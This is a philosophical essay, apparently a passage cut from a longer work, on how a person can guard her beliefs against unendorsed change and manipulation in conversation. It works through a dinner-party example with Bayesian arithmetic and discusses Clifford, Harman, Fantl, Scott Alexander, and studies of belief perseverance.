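# Guarding one's beliefs against unendorsed change and manipulation in conversation

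## What it means for a belief to change in a way one does not endorse

People learn most of what they know from other people, often in conversation. But conversation can also change what a person believes, or how she feels about someone, through a process she would reject if she could see it happening. Philosophers study such changes in work on autonomy and manipulation, and psychologists study them in work on persuasion and attitude change. Both literatures bear on what policy a person should follow about letting others change her mind.

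### A dinner

Suppose Ruth works with a man named Colin. Before a dinner at a friend's house, she would have put the chance that Colin is dishonest at 20%. When she gets home, she puts it at 50%.

Four things could have changed Ruth's opinion of Colin in between. The host told her that Colin had claimed the same hotel bill from the firm twice, which was new to her. He also kept mentioning Colin while telling stories about other people's fraud (a club treasurer who emptied the account, a builder who forged invoices). When he said Colin had always been a bit slippery, Ruth said she supposed so, though she doubted it, because she was his guest and did not want a quarrel. And she has admired him for years, mostly for his wit and the way he treats his friends.

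Now suppose that someone could show Ruth exactly what each of these did to her opinion. Which effects would she let stand?

Ruth would keep the effect of the hotel bill, because a double claim is some evidence of dishonesty. Her initial 20% chance that her colleague was dishonest is odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, she should multiply those odds by how many times likelier a double claim is from a dishonest colleague than from an honest but careless one. If she thinks it is twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 4, or about 33%. To reach 50% on the bill alone, she would have to think it four times as likely. So if "twice" is her considered view, about 17 points of the change came from something other than the bill.

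The stories about the treasurer and the builder don't justify those points, because other people's thefts are no evidence about Colin. If Ruth took the stories as a hint that the host knew something, she would have some reason, but then the sensible thing would be to ask him what he knew. Her own polite agreement doesn't justify the points either, since it is evidence only of her manners. It may still have influenced what she believes. *Cached Selves*, an online essay by Salamon and Rayhawk, argues that small remarks a person makes to please her company can become her beliefs. According to a later note on the essay, much of the related research on priming probably failed to replicate.

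Her admiration for the host is the hardest influence to judge. If he has a record of judging people correctly, his low opinion of Colin is evidence, and Ruth could accept having moved towards it. But she admires him for his wit and his kindness to friends, and neither is strong evidence that he can spot a dishonest bookkeeper. She might accept part of his effect on her belief and reject the rest, and she might not know how much to accept.

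### Beliefs, credences and associations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case, even if she doesn't have it in mind at the time. For example, Ruth believed all through dinner that Colin worked on her floor, without thinking about it.

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is often measured by the bets the person would accept. Before the dinner, Ruth's credence that Colin is dishonest is 0.2, so she would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he is dishonest and nothing if he is honest. After the dinner her credence is 0.5, and she would pay up to 50 cents. A person can have a high credence in a claim without believing it. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have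 a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. If asked whether she believes Colin is dishonest, Ruth would say no both before and after the dinner, because even a credence of 0.5 is too low for belief, so her answers would not reveal the change.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* notes that social psychologists tend to use the terms "attitudes" or "cognitions", while cognitive psychologists tend to use "expectations" or "credences". An experiment on attitude change may well be about what a philosopher would call belief.

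An association is a learned link between two ideas, or between an idea and a feeling, and it can change without changing anything the person would assert. Ruth might come home still saying 20% but feel a small jolt of unease when Colin's name appears in her inbox. Psychologists look for such links in people's emotional reactions, or in how quickly they sort paired words and faces. Whether the results reveal beliefs is disputed. According to the encyclopedia's entry on belief, the philosopher Tamar Gendler thinks they do not. She calls these automatic responses "aliefs" because they do not respond to evidence as beliefs do. If she is right, a policy about when to change one's beliefs might not affect Ruth's unease about Colin.

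Ruth could be cautious while still thinking that Colin is probably honest, for example by having someone check his expense claims. Philosophers would say that she does not yet *accept* that he is honest, because accepting something means deciding to treat the question as settled. She has more control over what she accepts than over what she believes, and she can withhold acceptance without changing her mind about anything.

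An update is any change in belief or credence, good or bad, in response to something new. Drift is unendorsed change that builds up in small steps, whether or not anyone intends it. Ruth would probably find her 30-point shift in one evening odd if she thought about it. Ten dinners that each moved her three points would take her just as far, but she would have no reason to stop and think after any one of them.

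Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most existing accounts into three families, and the dinner could fit each of them. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, which fits the fraud stories if they worked without Ruth noticing. Others see it as trickery, which would fit if the host knew something in Colin's favour and kept quiet about it. Still others see it as pressure short of coercion, such as the awkwardness of contradicting a man while eating his food. Each account misses clear cases. Nagging is hardly hidden, for example, and peer pressure need not deceive anybody. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of these attempts, ends with the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. The rough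 definition is enough here, because Ruth needs to know whether to keep her new opinion, and she can consider that without first deciding what to call the host's behaviour.

### A working test

As in the dinner example, a change in her beliefs is unendorsed if she would not accept it knowing how it came about.

The nearest philosophical account of unendorsed change is a condition that John Christman proposed for desires. Mele (2020) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman adds further conditions. When the idea is applied to beliefs, a person can also object that the process by which she acquired a belief had nothing to do with whether it is true. There is no obvious counterpart to that objection for a desire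 such as a taste in music.

Influence from other people is not enough to make a change in belief unendorsed. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that other people have helped shape everyone's values and preferences. This is even more plainly true of beliefs, since a person who disowned every belief she owed to someone else would have almost none left.

For this test, Ruth must know how her opinion changed but not whether Colin was honest. If she knew that too, she would keep true opinions and drop false ones, and the test could not distinguish endorsement from truth. The test also concerns the change itself, not the manner of the person who caused it. Ruth may think it spiteful of the host to bring up the hotel bill over dessert and still be glad to know about it.

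The standards that count are Ruth's own, as they were when she came to the dinner. Someone who spends months with a forceful friend may end up judging by that friend's assumptions (some writers call this "frame control"), and she would then approve of everything that had happened to her. Asking what her earlier self would have thought deals with that case, but people sometimes improve their standards by talking to others, and the earlier self might reject those improvements too. Neither choice of standards avoids both problems. The answer can also be unstable because the question is hypothetical. Whether Ruth would disown a change might depend on her mood that day, or on whether she dislikes the person who tells her about it.

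These difficulties are tolerable in cases like the dinner, because Ruth does not need a theory of endorsement to see that a story about a builder should not have changed her mind about Colin.

### Unendorsed, false, irrational, intended

A change in belief can be unendorsed even when it brings a person closer to the truth. Suppose that Colin has in fact been stealing for years. Then 50% is closer to the truth than 20%, and the fraud stories helped to bring Ruth there. She would still disown their influence, and rightly, because they would have moved her just as far if he were innocent. She cannot rely on such an influence in future, since it leads her to the truth only by luck.

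A change in belief that one endorses can still lead away from the truth. Suppose an accountant who Ruth knows is right about nineteen times in twenty reviews Colin's books and tells her in good faith that something is off. Ruth becomes more confident that Colin is dishonest, but this time the accountant is wrong and Colin is honest. Her belief is now less accurate, yet she would still endorse the way it changed, since she knew all along that the accountant sometimes errs.

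Critics of ideology have long distinguished beliefs with bad origins from beliefs that are false. *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of the philosopher Raymond Geuss, reports that he finds in Jürgen Habermas separate ways of freeing people from illusory beliefs. One can show them that the beliefs do not match the world, or that the beliefs have origins they would not accept on reflection. The reviewer calls the appeal to origins opaque, and some suspicion is fair, because exposing where a belief came from does not refute it. When Ruth sees how the stories worked, she loses her entitlement to the extra points. She has not learned that Colin is honest, so she should go back to what the hotel bill supports.

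A change of belief can be rational and still be unendorsed. In one version of the case, Colin noticed the double claim himself and repaid it the next morning, and the host knew this but left it out. What Ruth heard was true, but it was filtered evidence, meaning true information selected by someone who wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion. She had no reason to be suspicious and revised her opinion as a sensible person should on what she had heard, yet she would take the change back if she learned how the host had chosen his facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about accurate advertising and health information, either of which might manipulate through the choice of what to include.

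Conversely, a person can easily endorse a change in belief that has nothing to recommend it. Suppose Ruth, who firmly believes in handwriting analysis, sees that Colin's signature in the guest book slopes to the left and thinks the worse of him. If someone explained to her precisely what had happened, she would approve of the change. The test protects Ruth from influences she would disown, but not from her own bad standards.

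A belief can also change in a way its holder does not endorse without anyone intending it. The host may have meant nothing by the stories. Perhaps his own bookkeeper robbed him last spring, so he talks about fraud at every dinner, and Colin came up because he is the only one of Ruth's colleagues the host knows. The effect on Ruth is the same. Similarly, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate. A surgeon has to use some wording and may give it no thought, but few patients would probably be happy to learn that the wording had decided their choice.

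Whether such unplanned influence counts as manipulation depends on the account. Marcia Baron, whose view is discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, thinks it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and the presents make them feel guilty. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them even though she has no conscious intention of making them feel guilty. Ruth may care about this when she decides whether to be angry with the host, but it doesn't affect whether she should stay at 50%.

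A person can also intend to change someone's mind in a way that she would fully accept. The host might have invited Ruth solely to change her mind, then let her read the firm's expense records, including the pages that favour Colin. Even outright manipulation may pass the test. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses manipulation to keep her to her decision. She might well thank him afterwards, though the case concerns a choice more than a belief.

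### Three policies and five questions

Ruth cannot apply the working test at the table because it requires knowledge she lacks about the process. She needs a policy she can follow without that knowledge.

One candidate is the explicit-reasons rule, under which one changes a belief only when one can state the reason and has judged it good. A stricter rule is to keep a considered belief even against an argument one cannot answer. A third is to trust by default, letting what people say change one's beliefs and relying on an unspoken sense of when something is wrong.

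Given the numbers above, Ruth would move to about 33% under the explicit-reasons rule and stay there. Whether she actually would, and whether either rival would serve her better, depends on the answers to five questions.

- Do people notice when a conversation has changed their beliefs? If Ruth comes home convinced that she had always thought it about even, it will not occur to her to look for a reason.
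- Can a person tell learning from drift, for instance by keeping a record of her probabilities over time?
- Does influence get past a demand for reasons? Ruth might cite the hotel bill in all sincerity when it was the stories that made the bill look so damning.
- How good is the rule's discrimination, that is, how well does it tell good influences from bad, as distinct from how much it lets through overall? A policy of ignoring the host altogether would have kept out the fraud stories, and the hotel bill with them.
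- What does epistemic autonomy, the governing of one's own beliefs by one's own judgement, require? If Ruth's unspoken sense of people is part of her judgement, a belief that she owes to it may be as much her own as one that she can argue for.

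## The case for changing one's mind only for reasons one can state

To follow the explicit-reasons rule through a dinner, Ruth needs a routine, which might have five steps.

1. Notice a pull towards a new view.
2. Name the claim that the pull favours.
3. State the reason for it.
4. Ask whether that reason would persuade if someone else gave it, and how far.
5. Change the belief by that much, or set the claim aside.

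The rule works only on changes a person notices, because she won't start applying it unless she feels a pull. Naming the claim is easy to skip. At the table, Ruth probably just feels cooler towards Colin, which might favour the claim that he steals or only the claim that the host can't stand him. The host's remark about Colin being slippery is good evidence that the host dislikes him, but much weaker evidence that Colin steals.

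The fourth step separates a reason from the person who gave it. Suppose Ruth's sister, who has never met the host, told Ruth to think worse of Colin because a builder once forged some invoices. Ruth wouldn't see what the builder had to do with Colin. If her sister said that Colin had claimed a hotel bill twice, Ruth would ask when and for how much, and she would think somewhat worse of him. "You said yourself that he was slippery" wouldn't persuade her, because she knows why she said it. If the reason was that a very funny man, kind to his friends, has doubts about Colin, Ruth would want to know whether the man had been right about people before. She has a reason to think worse of Colin than the bill alone supports if she can think of two people the man saw through early, but not if she can think only of his jokes.

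The rule also needs the words "how far", because without them Ruth could sincerely cite the hotel bill and stay at 50%. The bill justifies moving only to about 33%, so she needs another reason for the other 17 points. Under the rule, she can count the bill for what it is worth as evidence, and the host's opinion as far as his record supports it. The rule excludes the stories and her own polite remark. It does not cover her unease at seeing Colin's name, which is not a claim.

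### What stated reasons are good for

One advantage of a stated reason over a mood is that Ruth can check it. Suppose she asks the accounts department about the hotel bill on Monday and learns that Colin had repaid it promptly, without being asked. An honest colleague is at least as likely to do that as a dishonest one, so the bill no longer counts against him. Ruth can go back to 20% because she knows how much the bill had added. If she had come home at 50% without asking why, she would not know how much of the increase came from the bill, and the accounts department could not help her check the rest.

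She can also show the reason to a colleague, who may know that the firm's software often submits claims twice. And she can remember the reason. In six months "the hotel bill" will still mean something to her, especially if she wrote it down, but she is unlikely to recall what gave her a general sense that Colin is a bit off.

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes a computer program, first published in 1979, that works out exactly what to withdraw when a reason fails. Each reason has a conclusion and two lists, "in" and "out". The program accepts the conclusion if it accepts everything on the "in" list and nothing on the "out" list. Ruth's reason would have "Colin claimed the bill twice" on the "in" list, "Colin promptly paid it back" on the "out" list, and "Colin is less honest than I thought" as its conclusion. Once she adds the repayment, the reason no longer supports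 the conclusion. If no independent reason supports it either, the program withdraws it, along with anything that rested on it alone, such as a belief that Colin shouldn't handle the petty cash. Nobody revises beliefs this precisely, but a person with no idea of her reasons cannot even approximate the procedure.

The best-known defence of such a rule is moral. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who sends an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that the ship is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and trusts Providence to protect the families on board. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe. He would be just as guilty if it had arrived, because his guilt depends on how he came to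 his belief rather than what he believed.

Clifford's other case is closer to the dinner. Some people on an island accuse the followers of a religion of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. They attack individual citizens and try to ruin their careers. A commission then finds that the accused are innocent, and that the accusers could easily have discovered this by making a fair inquiry. Ruth could make a fair inquiry too, since she works on the same floor as Colin.

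Clifford thinks even a small belief prepares a person to accept more of the same kind, and so lays "a stealthy train" in her thoughts that may one day explode into action. This is a fair description of drift. He worries even more about the habit of believing without support. A person who does this may do no harm by it, but she becomes more credulous, and the people around her learn to care less whether what they tell her is true. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, and that someone too busy to study a question should not hold a belief about it.

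Clifford's standard differs slightly from the explicit-reasons rule, because he asks for sufficient evidence, which a person might have without being able to put it into words. His shipowner can easily state a reason for trusting the ship, which is that it has survived many storms, and such a ship probably is somewhat more likely to survive the next one. The owner fails at the fourth step, because he would have sent for a surveyor if a rival had used that argument to try to sell him the ship. The case therefore supports the rule only for people who apply the fourth step honestly, and an owner who would have to pay for repairs may not do so.

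Clifford also thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not yet justify belief, because acting can produce the evidence that would. Ruth can have someone check Colin's claims without changing her opinion of him.

A reason can seem good at first and poor the next day. A reader commenting on Salamon and Rayhawk's essay therefore proposed a "thought quarantine", in which one observes and tests new ideas before adopting them, however convincing they seem. Someone who adopts an idea quickly may grow attached to it before noticing its flaws. The commenter was thinking of a blogger whose posts conveyed what it felt like to believe their conclusions, which made those conclusions too easy to accept without a day or two of suspended judgement. Other readers disagreed. One found the vivid posts easier to criticize, and another pointed out that one has to understand a theory from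 the inside before one can test it.

These are a few people's impressions of their own reading, and nobody measured anything. Still, Ruth would lose very little by waiting, and she could repeat the fourth step on Tuesday, when she isn't eating the host's food. Salamon and Rayhawk also suggest going back to the raw data, with some distrust of one's earlier conclusions from it. Ruth would start again from 20% and the hotel bill and see where she ends up, because 50% would probably feel right to her if she started there.

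Another argument for the rule is that it protects autonomy. The host can offer Ruth facts and arguments, but under the rule they should change her mind only after she has judged them. Clifford quotes Milton's remark that a man who believes things only because his pastor says so, without knowing any other reason, may be "a heretic in the truth". The man's belief is true, but he has left the judging to his pastor. Philosophers disagree about whether governing one's own beliefs requires this much.

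### A strict version and a weaker one

A strict version of the rule forbids changing one's mind without a stated reason, while a weaker version allows a provisional change if one marks it for review.

The strict version may ask for something Ruth can't do, since she can't simply choose her credence. If she finds herself at 50% on the way home, knowing that she ought to be at 33% may not lower it. The most she can do right away is act as if it were 33%.

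Under the weaker version, she writes down that the bill accounts for 33%, that she can't explain the rest, and that she will look at it again on Sunday. This is useful because a person may often sense that something is wrong some days before she can say what. Doyle's program can similarly adopt a belief as an assumption, which stands as long as nothing on the out list turns up.

How much the weaker version differs from the strict one depends on what Ruth does if she still has no reason on Sunday. If she keeps the 17 points, she is accepting unexplained changes by default and only keeping a record of them. If she gives them up, she is following the strict version after a delay of a few days. A defender of the rule should want her to give them up, because otherwise ten dinners could each leave her with three unexplained points, even if she marked every change for review.

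### Harman's objection: people cannot keep track of their reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people cannot keep track of their reasons and should not try. He was choosing between two kinds of theory about how to revise beliefs. On a foundations theory, as Doyle defines it, a person should hold a belief if and only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. Some beliefs are basic, and the others must rest on them through non-circular arguments. When the last reason for a belief fails, she should drop the belief. On a coherence theory, she may keep a belief as long as it fits her other beliefs, regardless of where it came from, and when she has to revise her beliefs, she should change as little as possible.

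The theories differ on what to do with beliefs whose reasons have been forgotten. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman thinks a foundations theory would require people to abandon most of their beliefs, because they no longer remember the original justifications. Trying to remember them all would clutter their minds with unnecessary information. He therefore prefers a coherence theory, on which a person should give up a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. Peter Gärdenfors, who also favours coherence, argues in a passage quoted by Doyle that the burden of keeping track of sources far outweighs the benefit, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

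Some well-known experiments seem to support Harman. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that these results had nothing to do with how the participants had done. The participants understood and accepted this, but the false results still heavily influenced how they rated their own ability. Observers who had watched everything, including the explanation, also kept much of their first impression.

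Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found a similar effect on a belief about the world. They gave Stanford students case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. In one version the successful man preferred risky choices, and in the other he preferred cautious ones. Each student wrote a page explaining the connection between risk preference and success. The experimenters then told two thirds of the students that the cases were fictitious, and asked everyone what percentage of risky choices they would expect from successful firefighters and from failed ones.

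Among students who still thought the cases were real, those given the "risky" version expected successful firefighters to make more risky choices than unsuccessful ones, by 51.8 percentage points on average. Those given the "cautious" version expected them to make fewer, by 14.2 points, so the two groups were 66 points apart. Among students who knew the cases were fictitious, the averages were 36.0 and −1.3, a gap of about 37 points. More than half of the effect therefore remained after students knew the evidence for it was fictitious. Students who never saw any cases averaged 25.5, which is roughly where those who knew the cases were fictitious should have returned. The experiment was small, with seventy students in all and ten or twenty in each group.

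People evidently do not revise their beliefs as a foundations theory says they should. It is less clear that Harman is right that, in such experiments, they fail because they lose track of their reasons. The firefighter students had little time to forget, and the experimenters had told them exactly which evidence to ignore. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the students' own explanations were partly responsible. A student who has worked out why a good firefighter must be willing to take chances will still find the idea plausible after being told to ignore the cases.

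That is awkward for the explicit-reasons rule, which makes people put things into words. Suppose Ruth asks herself why Colin might be dishonest and thinks of his expensive divorce. She has made the claim more vivid and learned almost nothing. A defender can answer that the rule requires a reason to think the claim is true, not just an explanation of why it would be true. Ruth should ask how she knows Colin is dishonest, and his divorce is little evidence of that. But this distinction is easier to state than to apply in conversation, and a person following the rule could well mistake a good explanation for a good reason.

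Some ways of discrediting evidence work better than others. In the 1975 experiments, Ross and colleagues generally got rid of the false self-ratings when they also explained how such impressions outlast their evidence. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found a similar result for memory. They showed people a short video of a theft, then asked questions containing false details, such as calling a woman's grey jacket red. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some participants still gave the false answers. In a second study, with 439 people, the experimenters named and described the false details in the debriefing, and the effect disappeared.

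This gives some support for keeping a record of reasons, although remembering a jacket is very different from judging a colleague. Someone can tell Ruth exactly what to discard only if one of them knows exactly what she took in. Even then, she may stop believing something about Colin but continue to picture it. Greenspan and Loftus describe an earlier experiment in which Otgaar and colleagues led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened. After the debriefing, 38% of those who had formed the memory no longer believed in the ride but still had remnants of the memory.

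The defender's best reply to Harman is that the rule applies at the moment of change. Ruth needs a reason when she moves to 33%, but she need not remember it afterwards. Harman's complaint is mostly about beliefs people already have, and Feldman points out that someone who has lost the original reason for such a belief often has a current one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. He thinks he would not be justified in believing that the weather would be sunny for Sunday's family picnic if he had neither a forecast nor a similar record to go on, and Ruth's 17-point change lacks support in the same way.

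The drawback of this reply is that if Ruth forgets the hotel bill, she can no longer discount it as evidence when it turns out to be innocent. She can, however, write down her reasons for the beliefs that matter most and forget the rest. Doyle similarly says of his program that a method of revising beliefs need not copy what people do unaided, and that people might prefer an outside system if they do better with it than on their own.

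Harman prefers a coherence theory because a foundations theory, which requires people to remember their reasons, is too hard to follow. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that remembering reasons is hard only in practice, since a computer with enough memory could do it. Millgram argues that working out how well a large set of beliefs hang together, through every chain of support between them, is probably hard in principle, so that no computer could do it in general. He can only say "probably" because Harman never defines coherence exactly. What a computer could do may not help a person with an ordinary memory, but if Millgram is right, difficulty is no reason to prefer a coherence theory.

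Harman's view also has an uncomfortable consequence for drift. He holds that a person may go on fully accepting something as long as she has no special reason to stop. He was writing about outright belief, but if the same principle applied to credences, and Ruth woke up at 50% and never wondered why, she could stay there. If she later realised that the story about the builder had changed her credence, she should go back. Until then, she could keep the results of drift along with every other belief whose grounds she has forgotten. That may be a sensible way to treat old beliefs, since most of them are fine, but it is also a reason to be more careful about accepting new ones.

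### Does the rule throw away small pieces of evidence?

People who think in credences have a different complaint, which is that waiting for a reason that seems worth stating means ignoring weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, anything even slightly more likely if a claim is true than if it is false should raise one's credence in the claim slightly. Most of what Ruth hears about Colin is weak evidence for or against a claim, and she would ignore nearly all of it.

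The loss can add up. Suppose Ruth picks up ten small signs about Colin, such as a pause before he answers a question about a receipt, some at work and some from the host's conversation. Suppose also that each sign is 1.1 times as likely if he is dishonest as if he is honest. One sign raises her probability that he is dishonest from 20% to about 21.6%. All ten, if they are independent, multiply her odds by about 2.6 and raise that probability to 39%. If she dismisses each one as too slight, she stays at 20% however many she sees. The rule is also lopsided, because it requires a reason for changing a belief but not for keeping one.

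A defender can point out that the rule sets no minimum strength for a reason. "He paused, and people with something to hide pause slightly more often" is a stated reason, worth about a point and a half. Under the weaker version, Ruth could also collect small signs by noting each pause, and after several she might have one respectable reason, that Colin hesitates whenever receipts come up. The rule excludes only evidence that she can't put into words at all.

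Harman's book, surprisingly, gives the defender some help. He argues that people could not revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because they would need probabilities for too many combinations of claims. There are 2ⁿ combinations of *n* claims, so thirty claims have more than a billion. If he is right, nobody can let everything she hears affect everything she believes. Millgram answers that most beliefs bear on one another only through a few others, so one could keep a small table of probabilities for each. If none of the thirty claims depends directly on more than three others, the tables need at most 240 entries. A computer can handle that easily, and a person might manage a rough version for one colleague.

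The harder problem is recognising a sign worth 1.1, because few people could feel the difference between it and a sign worth exactly 1, which is no evidence at all. Suppose that only five of Ruth's ten signs are real and the other five are worth 1. Her credence should then be about 29%. Counting all ten would put it at 39%, while ignoring them all would leave it at 20%, which is slightly closer. With these numbers, she does better to ignore the signs if five or fewer are real and to count them if six or more are. She might reasonably count them if they all came from a year of working beside Colin, but some came from an evening with a man who dislikes him.

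## The case for holding firm against arguments one cannot answer

The explicit-reasons rule protects Ruth from the fraud stories, because she can see that they are no reason to think worse of Colin. It protects her much less from a host who is good at giving reasons. Suppose he is a retired barrister who argues, from the firm's rising travel costs and the way it reimburses staff, that Colin must be padding his expenses. Ruth checks each step and finds no mistake. She can state the argument, and it would persuade her just as much if her sister gave it, so under the rule she should change her mind. But the host spent forty years arguing persuasively for whichever side hired him, and he might have been just as convincing about anyone else on her floor.

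Someone who holds firm admits that the argument sounds right and that she can't say what is wrong with it, but she keeps her belief. There are good reasons to do this, even though it looks like stubbornness.

### Rival theories that all convince

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* how he stopped trusting his judgement about ancient history. When he was young he read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, and couldn't believe he had been dumb enough to fall for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and the cycle repeated several more times.

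Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis if it is really a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Since all these theories had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he accepts what professors of archaeology think. If someone brings him a brilliant new argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then not change his mind. He calls this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychological term for giving up because nothing one tried has worked.

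Alexander defends this attitude with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by an argument gives him no evidence for its conclusion. More generally, he should ask how much more likely he is to meet a convincing argument for a theory if the theory is true than if it is false.

Suppose he gives a new theory of the Flood a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, before he hears the case for it, and suppose a true theory would certainly have a convincing case. If only one false theory in ten also had one, a convincing case should multiply his odds by ten and raise his credence to about 9%. But his own experience suggests a much higher rate, since at least three of the four accounts of the Flood are false and they still convinced him. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from so few cases, adds one success and one failure to the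 count, which turns three out of three into four out of five. A convincing case should then multiply his odds by only 1.25, raising his credence from 1% to about 1.25%.

Alexander's three false theories are a tiny sample that he did not pick at random, but the next theory he hears won't be a random one either. One reader made this point on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of the original version of the essay, *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which Alexander wrote under the name Yvain. The reader pointed out that people dismiss a heretical theory early if the arguments for it are weak. So the theories that reach an ordinary reader are mostly the ones that sound good, whether or not they are true. Another reader had never looked up the evidence for plate tectonics, and thought he might well lose a debate with someone who believed the Earth was shrinking.

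The calculation supports less than Alexander claims. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the person arguing with him is right. But ignoring a worthless argument leaves him at 1%, which is a slight possibility. And he should stay at exactly 1% only if false theories convince him as often as true ones. One LessWrong reader also objected that Alexander was only describing ignorance, which a person can cure by learning to tell good arguments from bad. Someone replied that most people, in most fields, shouldn't trust themselves to do this. Both may be right, since learning a field takes years and can't be done over one dinner.

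Based on the hotel bill, Ruth had put the chance that Colin is dishonest at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the barrister would certainly have a convincing case against a dishonest Colin. If he could also make one against an honest Colin nine times in ten, Ruth should raise her estimate only to about 36%. If he could do so only one time in four, she should raise it to 67%. Her estimate should therefore depend heavily on how well the barrister argues for false claims, which she might be able to find out without understanding travel costs.

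A defender of the explicit-reasons rule could accept all of this, because "he could have said as much about anybody" is a reason Ruth can state. The two policies differ when she doesn't know how often he convinces people of falsehoods, or when his argument is so gripping that she forgets to ask. In those cases the rule would let her accept his conclusion, while a policy of holding firm would not.

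### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

Alexander keeps his belief because he can't judge the argument. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks a person may also keep her belief because she already knows the answer. He defends this view in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) and summarises the case in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). By his definition, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become less confident when she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find the flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense.

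Fantl begins by claiming that a person can still know something when she can't find a flaw in an argument against it. Every step of Zeno's arguments that nothing moves can seem flawless, yet people who can't answer them still know that things move. Fantl adds that if something a person knows gives her decisive reason to act a certain way, she should act that way. For example, someone who knows a glass contains petrol should normally not drink it. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it. A person who knows that an argument's conclusion is false therefore knows that the argument is misleading, and should disregard it. Fantl means this to cover disputed questions too, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone or whether vaccines are safe.

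The case for holding firm depends largely on whether knowledge survives such arguments when the question is disputed. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, explains that Fantl thinks it often does, especially for amateurs, because unsurprising evidence is weak evidence. Suppose an amateur reads a technical article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry, who deny that smoking has been shown to cause cancer. She should expect to find no flaws in it, because she wouldn't recognise them. An expert who found none would have much more reason to worry. The same reasoning applies in the Flood calculation, where an argument counts for little if it would have convinced the reader anyway.

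Ballantyne agrees that the amateur can dismiss the article, but he thinks this is because she has heard that the experts agree that smoking causes cancer, and she knows who paid the authors. Fantl thinks she may not need this information, because the sense that a claim is obviously true is sometimes enough for knowledge. Ballantyne answers that such a sense is reliable only in someone who has absorbed plenty of the relevant facts, which an amateur has not done on a specialised topic. He also imagines an amateur who realises that she can stay confident only because she never did the work, since an expert who found no flaw in the argument would have to become at least a little less confident. Fantl replies that the amateur could just as well presume that an expert would find the mistake. He adds that laypeople have excellent support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as the belief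 that the Earth goes round the sun.

Ballantyne's account is safer to act on. An amateur can find out whether the experts agree and who paid for an article, but a false belief may feel just as obvious to her as a true one. If it seemed obvious to Ruth that Colin would never steal, that might only be because she likes him.

Ballantyne also doubts that Fantl's principle can guide anyone. Following it does harm whenever a person only thinks she knows, and on a disputed question, whether she knows is usually part of the dispute. Fantl grants that his book contains little advice on how to tell. He compares the principle to "if the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot", which is true even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill a person by relying on it. This is a fair defence of the principle, but the same comparison counts against adopting it as a policy. Shooting instructors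 tell their pupils to treat every gun as loaded because people are so often wrong about which guns are empty.

In any case, Ruth can't use the principle to justify ignoring the barrister. She thinks there is a one in three chance that Colin is dishonest, so she doesn't claim to know that he is honest. Her reason for holding firm would have to be Alexander's.

### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl accepts a conclusion that most philosophers find absurd. Saul Kripke presented the argument for it in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year.

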